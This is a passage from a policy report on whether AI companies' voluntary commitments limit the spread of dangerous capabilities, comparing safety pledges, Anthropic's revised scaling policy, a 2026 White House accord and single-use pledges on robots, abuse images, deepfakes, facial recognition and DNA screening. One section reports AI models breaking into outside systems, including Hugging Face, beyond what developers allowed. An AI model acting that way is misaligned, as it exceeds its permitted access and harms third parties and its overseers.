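*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models how long such a delay should last for an AI model that finds software flaws. A defender has to find a flaw, write a repair, test it and send it out. An attacker has to find the same flaw and build an attack, or work backwards from a published repair. Each week, each side can attempt only one step, and may have to retry it if it fails. Users take nine weeks to install a repair. The developer decides how many weeks the defender gets the new model before the attacker does, and each week of delay costs the developer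 something.

A defender benefits from a better model mainly when the attacker doesn't have it. Mozilla was in this position when it used early access to Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 flaws in Firefox, about ten times as many as it had found with the previous Claude model. Withholding the model from both sides doesn't help the defender much, and neither does giving it to both at once. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks become more frequent, because the attacker has fewer steps to complete and can attack while users are still installing repairs.

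The best delay for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks with two flaws to repair and 12 weeks with only one. The 24-week delay reduces the frequency of attacks in the model from 0.34 to 0.27. These numbers are rough because Landolt and colleagues got the success rates for each step from a panel of AI models playing security experts, and they chose how heavily to penalize delay themselves. Their finding that an early period for defenders is worthwhile in most of their simulations is more reliable than any particular number of weeks. They also assume a single defender who always gets early access, whereas a small hospital might have to wait along with the attackers.

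The model has only one developer, but it suggests how an agreement could help. The more a developer loses from each week of delay, the shorter the delay it chooses. Much of that loss comes from customers leaving for rivals, so it should shrink if the rivals wait as well. Under an agreement, each firm could therefore be willing to wait longer than it would alone, but only until an outsider publishes. If the outsider is four months behind, the 12-week delay would end before it publishes, but the 24-week delay would not.

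Another month of delay is worthwhile only if defenders use it to prevent more damage than the delay causes. Suppose a delay costs $20 million a month in lost sales and in harm to legitimate users who can't get the model. Repairs made in the first month prevent $80 million of damage, those in the second $50 million, those in the third $30 million and those in the fourth $10 million, so the delay is worth its cost for only three months. If an outsider publishes an equivalent model after two months, the agreement has still gained $90 million overall, but every further month of withholding costs $20 million and protects almost nobody. The members would do well to write into the agreement that it ends as soon as anyone can download an equivalent model.

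## What have AI companies signed, and does any of it limit the spread of capabilities?

Since 2023, AI companies have signed or endorsed five main sets of promises about powerful AI. None is a non-proliferation agreement, in which firms would promise one another to keep a specified model, capability or use from specified recipients. The closest were a 2023 promise to guard unreleased model weights against theft and a 2024 promise not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't reduce its severe risks to an acceptable level.

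All five texts are voluntary. In the table, "threshold" means the level of danger at which a company has to act, for example by withholding a model.

| Text and date | Who signed | Duty to withhold or secure a model | Who sets the threshold | Outside checks | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies, later 16 | Protect unreleased weights | No threshold | Outside experts help test models, but nobody checks compliance | None |
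| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Secure unreleased weights; don't develop or deploy a model whose severe risks stay above the threshold | Each company, with outside input | Outside evaluators "as appropriate"; public reporting | None |
| China's AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | 17 Chinese companies | Take suitable safety measures in open-source projects | No threshold | Openness towards the government and the public | None |
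| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September 2026 | 6 American companies | None | No shared threshold | An external auditor chosen by the company | None |
| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December 2026 | Nobody formally; at least 6 companies helped draft them | None | Left to a future international agreement | None | None |

### Guarding weights: the White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments range from testing models with independent experts to labelling AI-generated images. The third, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is to give access to unreleased model weights only to staff whose jobs require it, set up a programme to detect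 insider threats, and keep the weights in a secure environment.

This commitment covers theft and leaks. It doesn't stop a company from publishing its weights on purpose, because the stated aim was to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release", and a release approved by management is sanctioned. The companies also agreed to release weights only when they meant to and after considering the security risks, according to Hogan Lovells' *White House announces AI companies' voluntary commitments to address AI-related risks*. But a company that considered the risks and published anyway would have kept its promise.

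The commitments set no threshold of danger, and the July text applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4. A company that trailed the leaders could therefore keep publishing models outside the scope. This scope would have excluded Llama 2, a model weaker than GPT-4 that Meta had published three days before the announcement. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best one, which brings in companies that are catching up. The September scope is better for limiting proliferation, since open-weight models usually reach a capability some months after closed ones.

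### The Seoul promise not to deploy

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several continents agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The original 16 included Z.ai, listed as Zhipu.ai.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the commitments, under which each company first sets a threshold at which a severe risk would be intolerable. It then explains how it will keep the risk below that threshold, for example by changing the model's behaviour or securing its weights, and what it will do if a model reaches it. If nothing brings the risk back down, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

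That is a promise to withhold something. Publishing a model's weights is surely a way of deploying it, so a company that judged its model too dangerous would have to keep the weights private. It would also have to stop developing the model, which goes beyond non-proliferation and is closer to pacing.

Each company sets its own threshold. It should take input from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate", but it makes the final decision and also judges whether a model has reached the threshold. Suppose one signatory considers a model too dangerous to publish if it succeeds in 10% of attempts on ExploitBench, and another sets the threshold at 15%. The first would have to withhold a model that matched GLM-5.3's 12% success rate, but the second could publish it. Both would have kept their promises, and anyone could download the model. A group of firms that wants to contain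 a capability therefore needs a common threshold, because otherwise its most permissive member determines what becomes publicly available.

The definition of "frontier AI" leaves another gap because it covers only general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. GLM-5.3 trailed the best closed models when it came out, so Z.ai could argue that the commitments never applied to the model. Most developers of open-weight models could usually argue the same.

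### China's commitments

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed their own AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, thinks the Seoul text directly inspired them because the two are so similar, sometimes word for word. The signatories promised to test their models for severe threats, to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to build internal structures for security.

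They didn't promise to set thresholds or to withhold a model that crosses one. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive while the Chinese government was relying on AI for economic growth and still worried about the lasting effects of its crackdown on technology companies. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the text includes a line on adopting appropriate safety measures for open-source projects, which presupposes that companies will publish models.

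A Chinese pledge may still have more effect than an American one. An industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology led the Chinese effort, and Singer notes that an earlier pledge from the same alliance laid the groundwork for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the alliance adopted a clause on withholding certain model weights, the government might well turn it into law. Any agreement on open weights would need the Chinese developers, so it helps that they already have an alliance through which they can make joint promises.

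### Did companies keep the 2023 commitments?

Nobody set up a way to monitor the White House commitments, so outsiders can only judge compliance by what companies choose to publish. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the original wording to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies met them. They counted only documents the companies had released by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

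The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came top with 83%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%.

Model weight security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, at 17%. (One sentence in the paper gives 22.9%, but the individual scores average 17%.) It had three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Eleven of the 16 companies had published no adequate evidence on any of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two each, and only Anthropic had disclosed an insider-threat programme.

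A company that scored zero may still protect its weights, since companies have a good reason not to describe their defences to thieves. Some of the signatories also hardly develop models, so they have few weights to guard. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged about 44% on weight security, while the other ten companies all scored zero. That average is still poor for the companies whose weights a thief would most like to have, and one of the six, Meta, scored zero.

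The study also can't establish how much the commitments changed companies' behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69% overall and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to produce evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Every company met the indicator for reporting what its models can do, which also helps to promote them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing non-public information with the government, by giving a federal institute access to their models.

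Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show they had been fulfilled, fit each company's line of business, and require public reports. A promise not to publish certain model weights would be easy to check, because anyone could see a breach. It is harder to check whether a company is guarding its weights as promised, because it may have no evidence it can safely show the public.

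### Did companies keep the Seoul commitments?

The Seoul signatories each promised to publish a safety framework, with its thresholds and safeguards, before a summit in France in February 2025. By that November, eight of the 20 still hadn't, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Z.ai, one of the three, had published no thresholds against which GLM-5.3 could be checked.

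The other 12 companies did publish frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these for the nonprofit SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria set a very demanding standard for a young industry, and SaferAI staff helped write them. But a company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have done much better by adopting what other companies had already published. The study covers only documents, and a company may be more or less careful than its framework suggests.

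The parts about withholding were often vague. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate in terms an outsider could check. The promise in Seoul depends on that definition, because outsiders can't show that a company has deployed an intolerable model if it never said what it would find intolerable.

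Several companies also judged a model's danger relative to what competitors had already released. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely" enable a threat. Google DeepMind revised its framework to let it justify deploying a model that added little risk compared with competitors' models. Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival had reached the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards.

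This rule is partly sensible, because withholding a capability that people can already download achieves little. But it also means that one firm's release loosens every other firm's promises. After Z.ai published GLM-5.3, for example, a new model with the same hacking ability would no longer "uniquely" enable anything. And if every firm may release a model slightly more dangerous than the best available, ten releases can add up to a large increase in danger without any firm breaking its own rule.

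Some frameworks became weaker over time. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but in August it wrote only that it "may" give qualified outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. The Seoul commitments allow companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for this change or for several of Google DeepMind's changes.

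Legislators have started to set penalties for violating these documents. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The law gives companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to write them as loosely as possible.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

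Anthropic made the strongest promise of this kind. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, it committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. If a model became too capable for its safeguards, Anthropic would have to stop, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it released a third version of the policy without that unilateral commitment.

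Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It also found that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the US government was not inclined to regulate, and that a company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone, such as protecting its model weights against the most capable states. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

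Stelling and colleagues contrast this change with those at xAI and Google DeepMind because Anthropic explained it at length. Anthropic followed the Seoul procedure for changing course, even though it gave up a promise very similar to the central one in the Seoul text. The Seoul commitments therefore have a serious weakness, because a company can abandon the most important part and still comply by publishing a good explanation.

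Anthropic's argument describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that cooperates alone is left worse off. The argument is stronger against a unilateral pause than against unilateral limits on access, because a company that stops training falls behind, while one that limits who can use its model loses sales but can still use the model for research. Two months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, although no agreement with its competitors required it to.

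The decision should make people cautious about any single firm's promise to hold back when doing so would put it at a serious disadvantage. Anthropic had built much of its reputation on its promise, but gave it up as competition grew. Its reasons also suggest that a joint promise might last longer, because a company that objects to pausing when its rivals won't has no such objection if they make the same promise and everyone can check that they keep it.

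### The White House accord and its four layers

In the summer of 2026, several AI models broke into computer systems that their developers had not meant them to reach. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems without permission, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own. On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

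The signatories agreed to four layers of control, which Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes in full. First, the company monitors its models' capabilities and behavior during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and ensures that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks whether this monitoring works and whether the company fixes the problems it finds. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that somebody acts on them.

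These layers could catch a careless test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in, but they do very little to limit proliferation. Suppose Meta trains a model that builds attacks as well as Mythos Preview did. Its monitors detect the ability, the internal team and the auditor confirm that the monitoring works, and the board committee reads their reports. Meta could still publish the weights the next day. The accord would be an obstacle only if Meta itself had decided that the ability was an "issue" it needed to fix.

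None of the four layers covers who may obtain a model, when a company may publish weights, or how well it must guard them. There is no shared threshold, and the controls check whether a model behaves "as intended", which does little to help when the model follows a criminal's instructions for an attack. The accord is weaker on weights than the commitments that four of the same companies made to the White House in July 2023.

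The list of signatories is also short. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 and in Seoul but did not sign this time. Amazon makes the strongest American open-weight model. No Chinese company signed.

According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories will meet to establish standards and best practices, and they accept that it may make sense to turn the accord's four steps into law later. Firms could use those meetings to strengthen the accord, for example by agreeing on a common test for dangerous capabilities. So far, though, the accord is based on the idea that each company is responsible for its own technology, whereas a non-proliferation agreement would also give each company obligations to the others.

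### Should companies police themselves?

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies understood they had to police themselves. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the leaders of every major American lab had taken a significant step by committing to several layers of audits and reviews.

Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* makes a fuller defence, arguing that companies can change their controls as the technology changes, without waiting for a legislature. They can hire a specialised auditor without the government having to license one first, and the auditor may find a fault before it hurts anybody. If something goes wrong, the records should help a court distinguish negligence from an accident. Because the companies made their promises in public, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection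 agency, might be able to punish those that break them.

The point about flexibility is good, since a law written in 2024 would probably have included little about models escaping from tests. The point about enforcement by the commission is less convincing, because the commission would need to prove that a company had broken a specific promise, and "robust internal controls" is not very specific. It would also have to be willing to act against companies that the president trusts to police themselves. Even the Cato Institute, which generally favours light regulation, complains that the accord doesn't make clear when the government may intervene or with what tools.

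The September accord was easy to criticize because it named no auditor and carried no penalty. PYMNTS pointed out that companies also don't have to publish their audit results, so the public could learn that an audit had taken place but not that it had found serious faults. The accord set no deadline for developers either, whereas the European Central Bank had given the largest eurozone banks, which are likely targets of AI-driven attacks, until the end of October to show how they would defend themselves.

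The criticism about deadlines is now partly outdated. Officials and the six companies agreed on deadlines on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet. LaCasse notes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody has said what happens to a company that misses a deadline. The companies can still choose their own auditors, and there is still no penalty.

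Self-policing may work reasonably well against the danger the accord addresses. A company whose model escapes and attacks another business faces lawsuits, angry customers and an embarrassing investigation, so it has its own reasons to want good controls. It has much less to lose when a paying customer misuses the model undetected, or when criminals download weights it published a year earlier. A promise to limit access would need outside enforcement most in those cases, which the accord doesn't cover.

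### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026, King Charles III launched ten principles for AI at a Buckingham Palace reception, with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies among the guests. The principles came out of a September meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, where the king warned the companies about dangerous technologies "falling into the wrong hands". His warning was about proliferation, but the principles require companies to do very little about it.

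Reports differ on whether anyone signed. LaCasse describes several developers as signatories, while Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that the companies helped draft the principles and agreed to them but that none has formally signed. The difference hardly matters, because there is no enforcement and no duty to report. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that the Ditchley Foundation, the British charity that ran the negotiations, wanted to set out values and limits for judging later choices rather than prescribe a regulatory system.

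One passage in the principles comes close to non-proliferation by calling for international agreement on absolute limits for biological weapons, AI that copies itself without human help, and attacks on critical systems. It also calls for holding to account anyone who builds dangerous capabilities without safeguards. Another passage, quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), gives developers and deployers "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". A developer that publishes weights can foresee that somebody will remove the safeguards, so a court or legislature that took this principle seriously might make publication more expensive. The principles do not specify how much of the harm the developer would be responsible for.

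The companies left the hardest limits to governments. Stuart Russell, who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed the principles but thinks companies can't keep deciding alone what happens, according to Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026). He complained that the companies warn of existential risks from their own products while governments offer them tax breaks and data centres. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify a global AI agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. If open-weight models stay about four months behind the frontier, people will by then have been able to download models with today's most advanced hacking capabilities for more than half a year.

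## Have company pledges about a single use of AI held?

General safety commitments mostly let each company decide which models are too dangerous. A pledge against a single use, such as mounting guns on robots, leaves less room for interpretation, so outsiders have a better chance of seeing whether companies keep it. Few companies have clearly broken such pledges, partly because some promised little that anyone could check. But people who wanted the forbidden product could often get it anyway, either from a company that had promised nothing or by altering something they had bought.

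### The pledge not to arm robots

In 2022 people were posting videos of guns they had strapped to four-legged robots. That October six robot makers responded with an open letter. Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree promised not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or support anyone else in doing so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses carefully, but only "when possible". They said they had no objection to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement. *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* (Crowe, 2022) reprints the letter in full.

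A video can show a rifle on a robot's back, but not who mounted it. If the maker did, it has clearly broken the pledge. If a customer did, whether the maker broke the pledge depends on whether it helped or could have found out beforehand what the customer wanted the robot for.

Boston Dynamics appears to have kept its pledge, though doing so lost it a new source of revenue. Its terms of sale forbid customers to use its robots as weapons or to harm or intimidate anyone, according to its *An Ethical Approach to Mobile Robots in Our Communities*. In 2026 it dropped a sale of its Spot robot to a firm that supplies police departments, as Semafor's *Worker backlash over flash bang grenades sank Boston Dynamics robot deal* reported. The robots could have set off flash-bang grenades, which stun people with light and noise, in stand-offs with armed suspects. The company's ethics committee had at first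 approved the sale, according to a former employee, but employees protested, so staff evidently disagreed about what counts as a weapon. The company then withdrew, saying that the deal risked undermining the pledge.

The company still sells unarmed robots to police and armed forces, which the pledge allows. Its chief legal officer told Congress that American and allied military agencies use them to deal with improvised bombs and guard sensitive areas (Fiorillo (2026), in *Testimony of Jason Fiorillo*).

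Unitree's case is harder to judge. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers training in Cambodia with a Unitree robot that carried an assault rifle. The NZ Herald reported that Unitree said it did not sell to China's military, and that nobody outside knew how the army had got the robot. In Newsio's *China’s robotic dogs still a novelty to most* (2024), Unitree's marketing manager, Duke Huang, said that the company had learned about the armed robot from the internet and couldn't control what buyers did with its robots.

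Armed Unitree robots have kept appearing since then. Kharon, a firm that sells data on sanctions and other business risks, describes a Chinese army video from April 2025 in which a Unitree Go2 hits a target with an automatic rifle. That July, a college in Chongqing showed one Unitree robot with a rifle and another launching a rocket. *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that an armed version of a newer Unitree model had appeared in military drills weeks before the company unveiled it.

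No public evidence shows that Unitree fitted any of these weapons. According to Kharon, US Marines, like Chinese soldiers, have also armed a Unitree robot, testing one with a rocket launcher in November 2023. Fiorillo, who works for a competitor, says that a flamethrower robot on sale in the United States is obviously a rebranded Unitree. Kharon also found that the purpose-built "robot wolf" that the Chinese army uses for much of its armed robot work comes from a subsidiary of a state-owned defence group. That subsidiary never signed the pledge.

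The evidence is worse for Unitree on its promise to review customers. Kharon found that at least eight universities that bought its products hold licences for classified defence research or manufacturing. One of them, North University of China, stated in December 2022, two months after the pledge, that its purchase was for "weapon science and technology". A careful review should have caught that order, unless the university bought the robots through a reseller or gave Unitree a different reason.

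Younten (2026), in *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World*, writes that Unitree confirmed supplying army units through universities linked to the military. This conflicts with the company's denials, and Kharon, after its own investigation in 2025, still considered it unclear how the army had acquired the robots. In March 2025, China restricted what people may publish about its military, so Unitree may be unable to disclose what it knows, and outsiders may never find out. Videos can also mislead. The German broadcaster DW found that a widely shared clip of Unitree-style humanoid robots at shooting practice was AI-generated.

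The pledge has done little to limit the supply of robots that people can arm. Unitree sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, according to Reuters' *How U.S. military funding propelled China’s robot dogs*, and launched the Go2 at $1,600. Kharon puts the price of Boston Dynamics' Spot at $75,000. Somebody who wants to arm a robot therefore has little reason to try to deceive Boston Dynamics. The US government has since acted against Unitree, but for national security reasons. The Pentagon put the company on a list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, and in July the Federal Communications Commission banned imports of future foreign-made models. Neither measure stops Americans from arming robots they already own.

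### Child sexual abuse material

In April 2024 AI companies committed to the Safety by Design principles, which aim to stop AI from producing or spreading sexual abuse images of children. Thorn, a nonprofit that works to protect children from sexual exploitation, organised the effort with another nonprofit, All Tech Is Human. The companies include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, as well as Stability AI, which develops image models, and Civitai, a website where people share such models.

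The companies agreed to keep abuse images out of their training data, test models for child safety before releasing them, and prevent their services from spreading harmful tools. The last commitment is very close to non-proliferation, because a website that refuses to host a model built to make abuse images denies people a capability. However, Meta (2024) wrote that it would apply the principles "as appropriate", which lets the company decide when to follow them.

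Nearly everyone agrees about the harm, and the images are illegal in most countries, so a company loses no legitimate customers by refusing to make them. But outsiders would find most failures hard to detect, because they can't inspect private training data and the law limits who may test whether a model produces such images. The main check is therefore a promise to publish progress reports.

The first annual report, *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), covers 11 companies. Five of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Stability AI) pointed to documents they had already published, in some cases alongside answers to Thorn's survey. Thorn did not audit any of this information, and companies could choose whether it would compare their answers with their commitments and list what they had left undone.

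Some of the answers are more useful than others. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, reported that it had checked all of its training data and found no abuse material. This is to be expected, because it uses only footage that the studios supply with the consent of the people shown. Google reported finding abuse material in data it was preparing for training in 2025, and said it had notified the American centre that collects such reports. Google's answer is better evidence that a check works, because its check found abuse material. Mistral described its filters but chose not to disclose how well they perform.

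Thorn's annual summary, *Safety by Design* (2025), reports that the companies blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content and removed hundreds of models built to create abuse images. Those numbers are substantial if they are right, but nobody can calculate what share of the problem they represent without knowing how many attempts succeeded or how many such models remain online.

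Thorn found the biggest gaps where capabilities spread to other people. It wants developers to give open-weight models the same safeguards as their closed ones. Model-sharing sites don't consistently check what people upload, and search engines don't consistently hide "nudifiers", apps that turn photographs of people into fake nudes. A site that deletes a model can't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

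Harm can also come from companies outside the group. In January 2026, people used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images, and posted many of the images on the social network X. xAI was not among the 11 companies in Thorn's report. It restricted the feature after regulators in several countries opened investigations, but a voluntary pledge by its competitors could not have forced it to do so.

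### The Munich accord on election fakes

In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a fake voice of President Biden encouraged them to stay at home. Analysts traced the voice to software from the company ElevenLabs. The next month ElevenLabs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference. The accord had 20 signatories at first and 27 a year later, by Just Security's count.

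The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers election content that people create and distribute with AI to deceive, without disclosing how they made it. *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024) reported that the companies promised "reasonable precautions". They didn't promise to refuse all requests for fake candidates or to delete every fake they found. If somebody had made another fake Biden call with a signatory's software the following week, the company could have replied that it had taken reasonable precautions and they had failed.

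It is therefore hard to say what would count as a breach. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, complained early on that the commitments were unenforceable and included no way to measure progress. Three months after the signing, researchers and policymakers told CyberScoop that they hadn't seen enough concrete action.

The Brennan Center assessed the results in February 2025. According to its methods appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), it rated how substantial and complete each company's account of its own work was. It assumed good faith and did not check the claims against outside information, so a company could earn a good rating by describing its policies well, whether or not they stopped any fakes.

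Meta said that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around major votes in 2024. That suggests a smaller problem than many people had feared, but it is little evidence of whether companies kept to the accord. Campaigners and foreign governments may not have needed AI, because they can mislead voters with an old photograph and a false caption. The figure also leaves out any fakes convincing enough that fact-checkers didn't recognise them as AI.

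The organisers held further discussions in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024 and in Munich in February 2025. But the companies wrote the accord for the 2024 elections, so a company that dropped its precautions in 2026 could argue that it had broken no promise.

### Facial recognition and the police

In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies limited police access to their facial recognition technology within four days of one another, without any agreement between them. IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*). Google had been withholding the technology from sale since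 2018.

Civil liberties groups had been criticising facial recognition for years. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's Rekognition software, which wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with photographs of criminal suspects, as the Washington Examiner's *Tech giants back off from providing facial recognition to police* reports.

Amazon hoped that a year would give Congress time to pass suitable rules, according to Computer Weekly. Congress didn't, and in 2021 Amazon extended its suspension indefinitely, as Crockford of the ACLU reported. In 2024 Microsoft also barred American police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. Both companies therefore kept their restrictions for years, though no contract or agreement required them to.

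There has been some argument about exactly what the pledges cover. In January 2024 a Justice Department list of AI projects showed that the FBI was starting to use Amazon's Rekognition to search images for items such as weapons. Amazon replied that its suspension covered only face matching in criminal investigations. In 2023 IBM won a British government contract worth about $70 million for a biometrics system that includes face matching for police and immigration officials. IBM said this was not the general-purpose technology it had given up. The public learned of both projects from government records. Public bodies often have to disclose what they buy, which is an advantage of pledges that restrict sales to them.

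These decisions cost the companies little at the time. IBM's facial recognition business was already minimal, according to The Hustle's *Big Tech is social distancing from facial recognition, sort of*, and Microsoft said it wasn't selling the technology to American police departments. After 2020, the police could still buy facial recognition from specialist suppliers, including Japan's NEC, France's Idemia and the American company Clearview AI, which lets investigators search billions of photographs collected from the internet. US immigration authorities were still buying Clearview's service in 2025.

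### Screening orders for DNA

The longest-running case involves gene synthesis companies, which make DNA to order. A customer sends a genetic sequence over the internet, and the company makes the DNA and posts it to them. Gene-length pieces can arrive in about a week, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), published by EBRC, an American research consortium for engineering biology. Most orders are for ordinary research, but somebody could order parts of a dangerous virus. In 2006 a reporter for The Guardian had a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat.

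The industry needed several attempts to organise a response. One early group arranged for companies to report suspicious orders to the FBI, but it depended on volunteers and gradually became inactive, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA*. A group of German companies then agreed that they should not compete on biosecurity. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed a cheaper, fully automated check, but after critics objected, the industry settled on having an expert look at suspicious matches. Two rival industry groups published codes based on this approach within 16 days of each other that November.

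The International Gene Synthesis Consortium became the main one of those groups. Its members compare every order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. If a sequence matches, an expert decides whether it is dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. The company can then ask questions, refuse the order or report it.

The five founding companies had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. By 2022 the consortium had 23 members, but a later statement reproduced by SynBioBeta still puts its share at about 80%. Both figures are the industry's own estimates. If they are roughly right, the consortium kept up with a growing market but never covered all of it.

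The consortium covers 80% of capacity, but it could stop a smaller share of attackers, because someone who wants to avoid screening will look for a supplier that doesn't screen and needs only one. This gap is less serious if the suppliers outside the consortium are hard to find, slow, or unwilling to serve strangers, and some of them screen too.

Members pay for the experts and software that screening requires, and these costs become harder to bear as DNA gets cheaper. If screening costs $5 an order, it adds 1% to a $500 order but 10% to a $50 one, so a competitor that skips it gains a larger advantage every year. Screening also makes honest customers wait, and a company may lose them as a result.

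Outsiders can't easily tell whether a member is screening properly, because customers' orders are confidential. Applicants must show that they can screen, but EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) points out that the consortium doesn't require them to pass another test later. In 2025 researchers also found a weakness that let some dangerous sequences get past screening software, and the software's developers have since fixed most of it. Regular test orders, in which an inspector poses as a customer, would catch a careless company fairly cheaply.

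Governments have gradually moved towards making screening compulsory. The United States issued voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 it published a framework requiring federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, though a presidential order in May 2025 called for a revised version. The European Commission proposed legal duties for suppliers in December 2025. Because the American approach works through buyers, it gives suppliers a reason to screen even in countries that don't require it. Access to this large group of customers can make up for the cost of screening.

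A DNA company can refuse a request, as can an AI developer that runs a model on its own servers. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that print DNA. Without built-in screening, these machines remove the chance to refuse, as downloading an open-weight model does. Manufacturers can build screening into the machines, and owners will find it harder to remove than the safeguards in an open-weight model, especially if the machine has to contact the manufacturer before each job.

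### How the cases compare

| Case | How clear is the limit? | Would outsiders see a breach? | Cost to the companies | Who else supplies it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed robots, 2022 | Clear on fitting weapons, vague on checking customers | They can see the weapon, but often not who fitted it | One known lost sale for Boston Dynamics; possibly much more for a firm with military buyers | Military manufacturers, and customers who modify robots |
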